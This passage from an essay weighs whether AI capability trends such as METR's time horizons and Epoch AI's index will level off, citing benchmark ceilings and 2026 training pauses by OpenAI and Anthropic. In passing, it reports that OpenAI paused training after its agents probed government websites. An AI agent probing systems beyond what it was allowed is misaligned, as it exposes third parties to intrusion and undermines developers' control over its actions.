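The two-technology model has had no comparable test. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, but METR's chart ends in May, with Claude Mythos Preview.

METR can't easily extend its chart of AI time horizons, because estimating the task length at which a system fails half the time requires enough tasks the system fails at. The longest available tasks take people about 30 hours, and adding longer ones looks difficult, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. For Lindy's law, the trend resembles an unsolved conjecture, because it lasted at least until May 2026 and the chart can't show whether or when it ended.

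Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, also question what a doubling means. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task is for AI. Tasks that take a person longer are harder for AI, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

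They don't dispute the exponential trend, but their result means that a bend in METR's curve can come from the choice of tasks instead of from AI research, and that tasks longer than 30 hours could produce another flat or steep stretch. Epoch AI looks for changes of pace by taking the logarithm of METR's horizons, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. This makes a change in the rate easier to see but can't correct for an uneven set of tasks.

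Epoch's index has no ceiling in hours, so it can cover the period after METR's chart stops. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above Epoch's trend of 14 since September 2024. Leading systems had evidently not levelled off by September, but one model released two months after the predicted turning point is weak evidence against a slowdown that might take a year to show.

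Scores on a single test can also flatten because they are close to the maximum, however much AI improves. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, so it can't rise much further.

### Stopping on purpose

Airspeed records stopped rising partly because nobody was willing to pay for faster aircraft or permit them. Similar decisions began to affect AI in 2026. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

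In September OpenAI also paused training of its latest models, and it will resume only when it is confident that it has further safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

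None of this had ended the trend by the time of those reports. If capabilities double every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about a ninth of a doubling, which is too little to see on any of these charts. A longer pause would be visible, but it might be hard to tell from the charts why the trend had flattened. Outside testers mostly measure models they can use, so the published trend could also flatten if companies stopped releasing models but kept developing them privately.

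A decision to stop also depends on what the trend has already produced. The reported reason for the September pause was the behaviour of very capable systems, and Nguyen and Fithian say that METR's chart helped build support for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. If each more capable model makes a halt more likely, the hazard rate rises as the trend gets older, and Lindy's law will overestimate how much longer it will last. Competition between companies and countries makes a halt less likely, and in September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.
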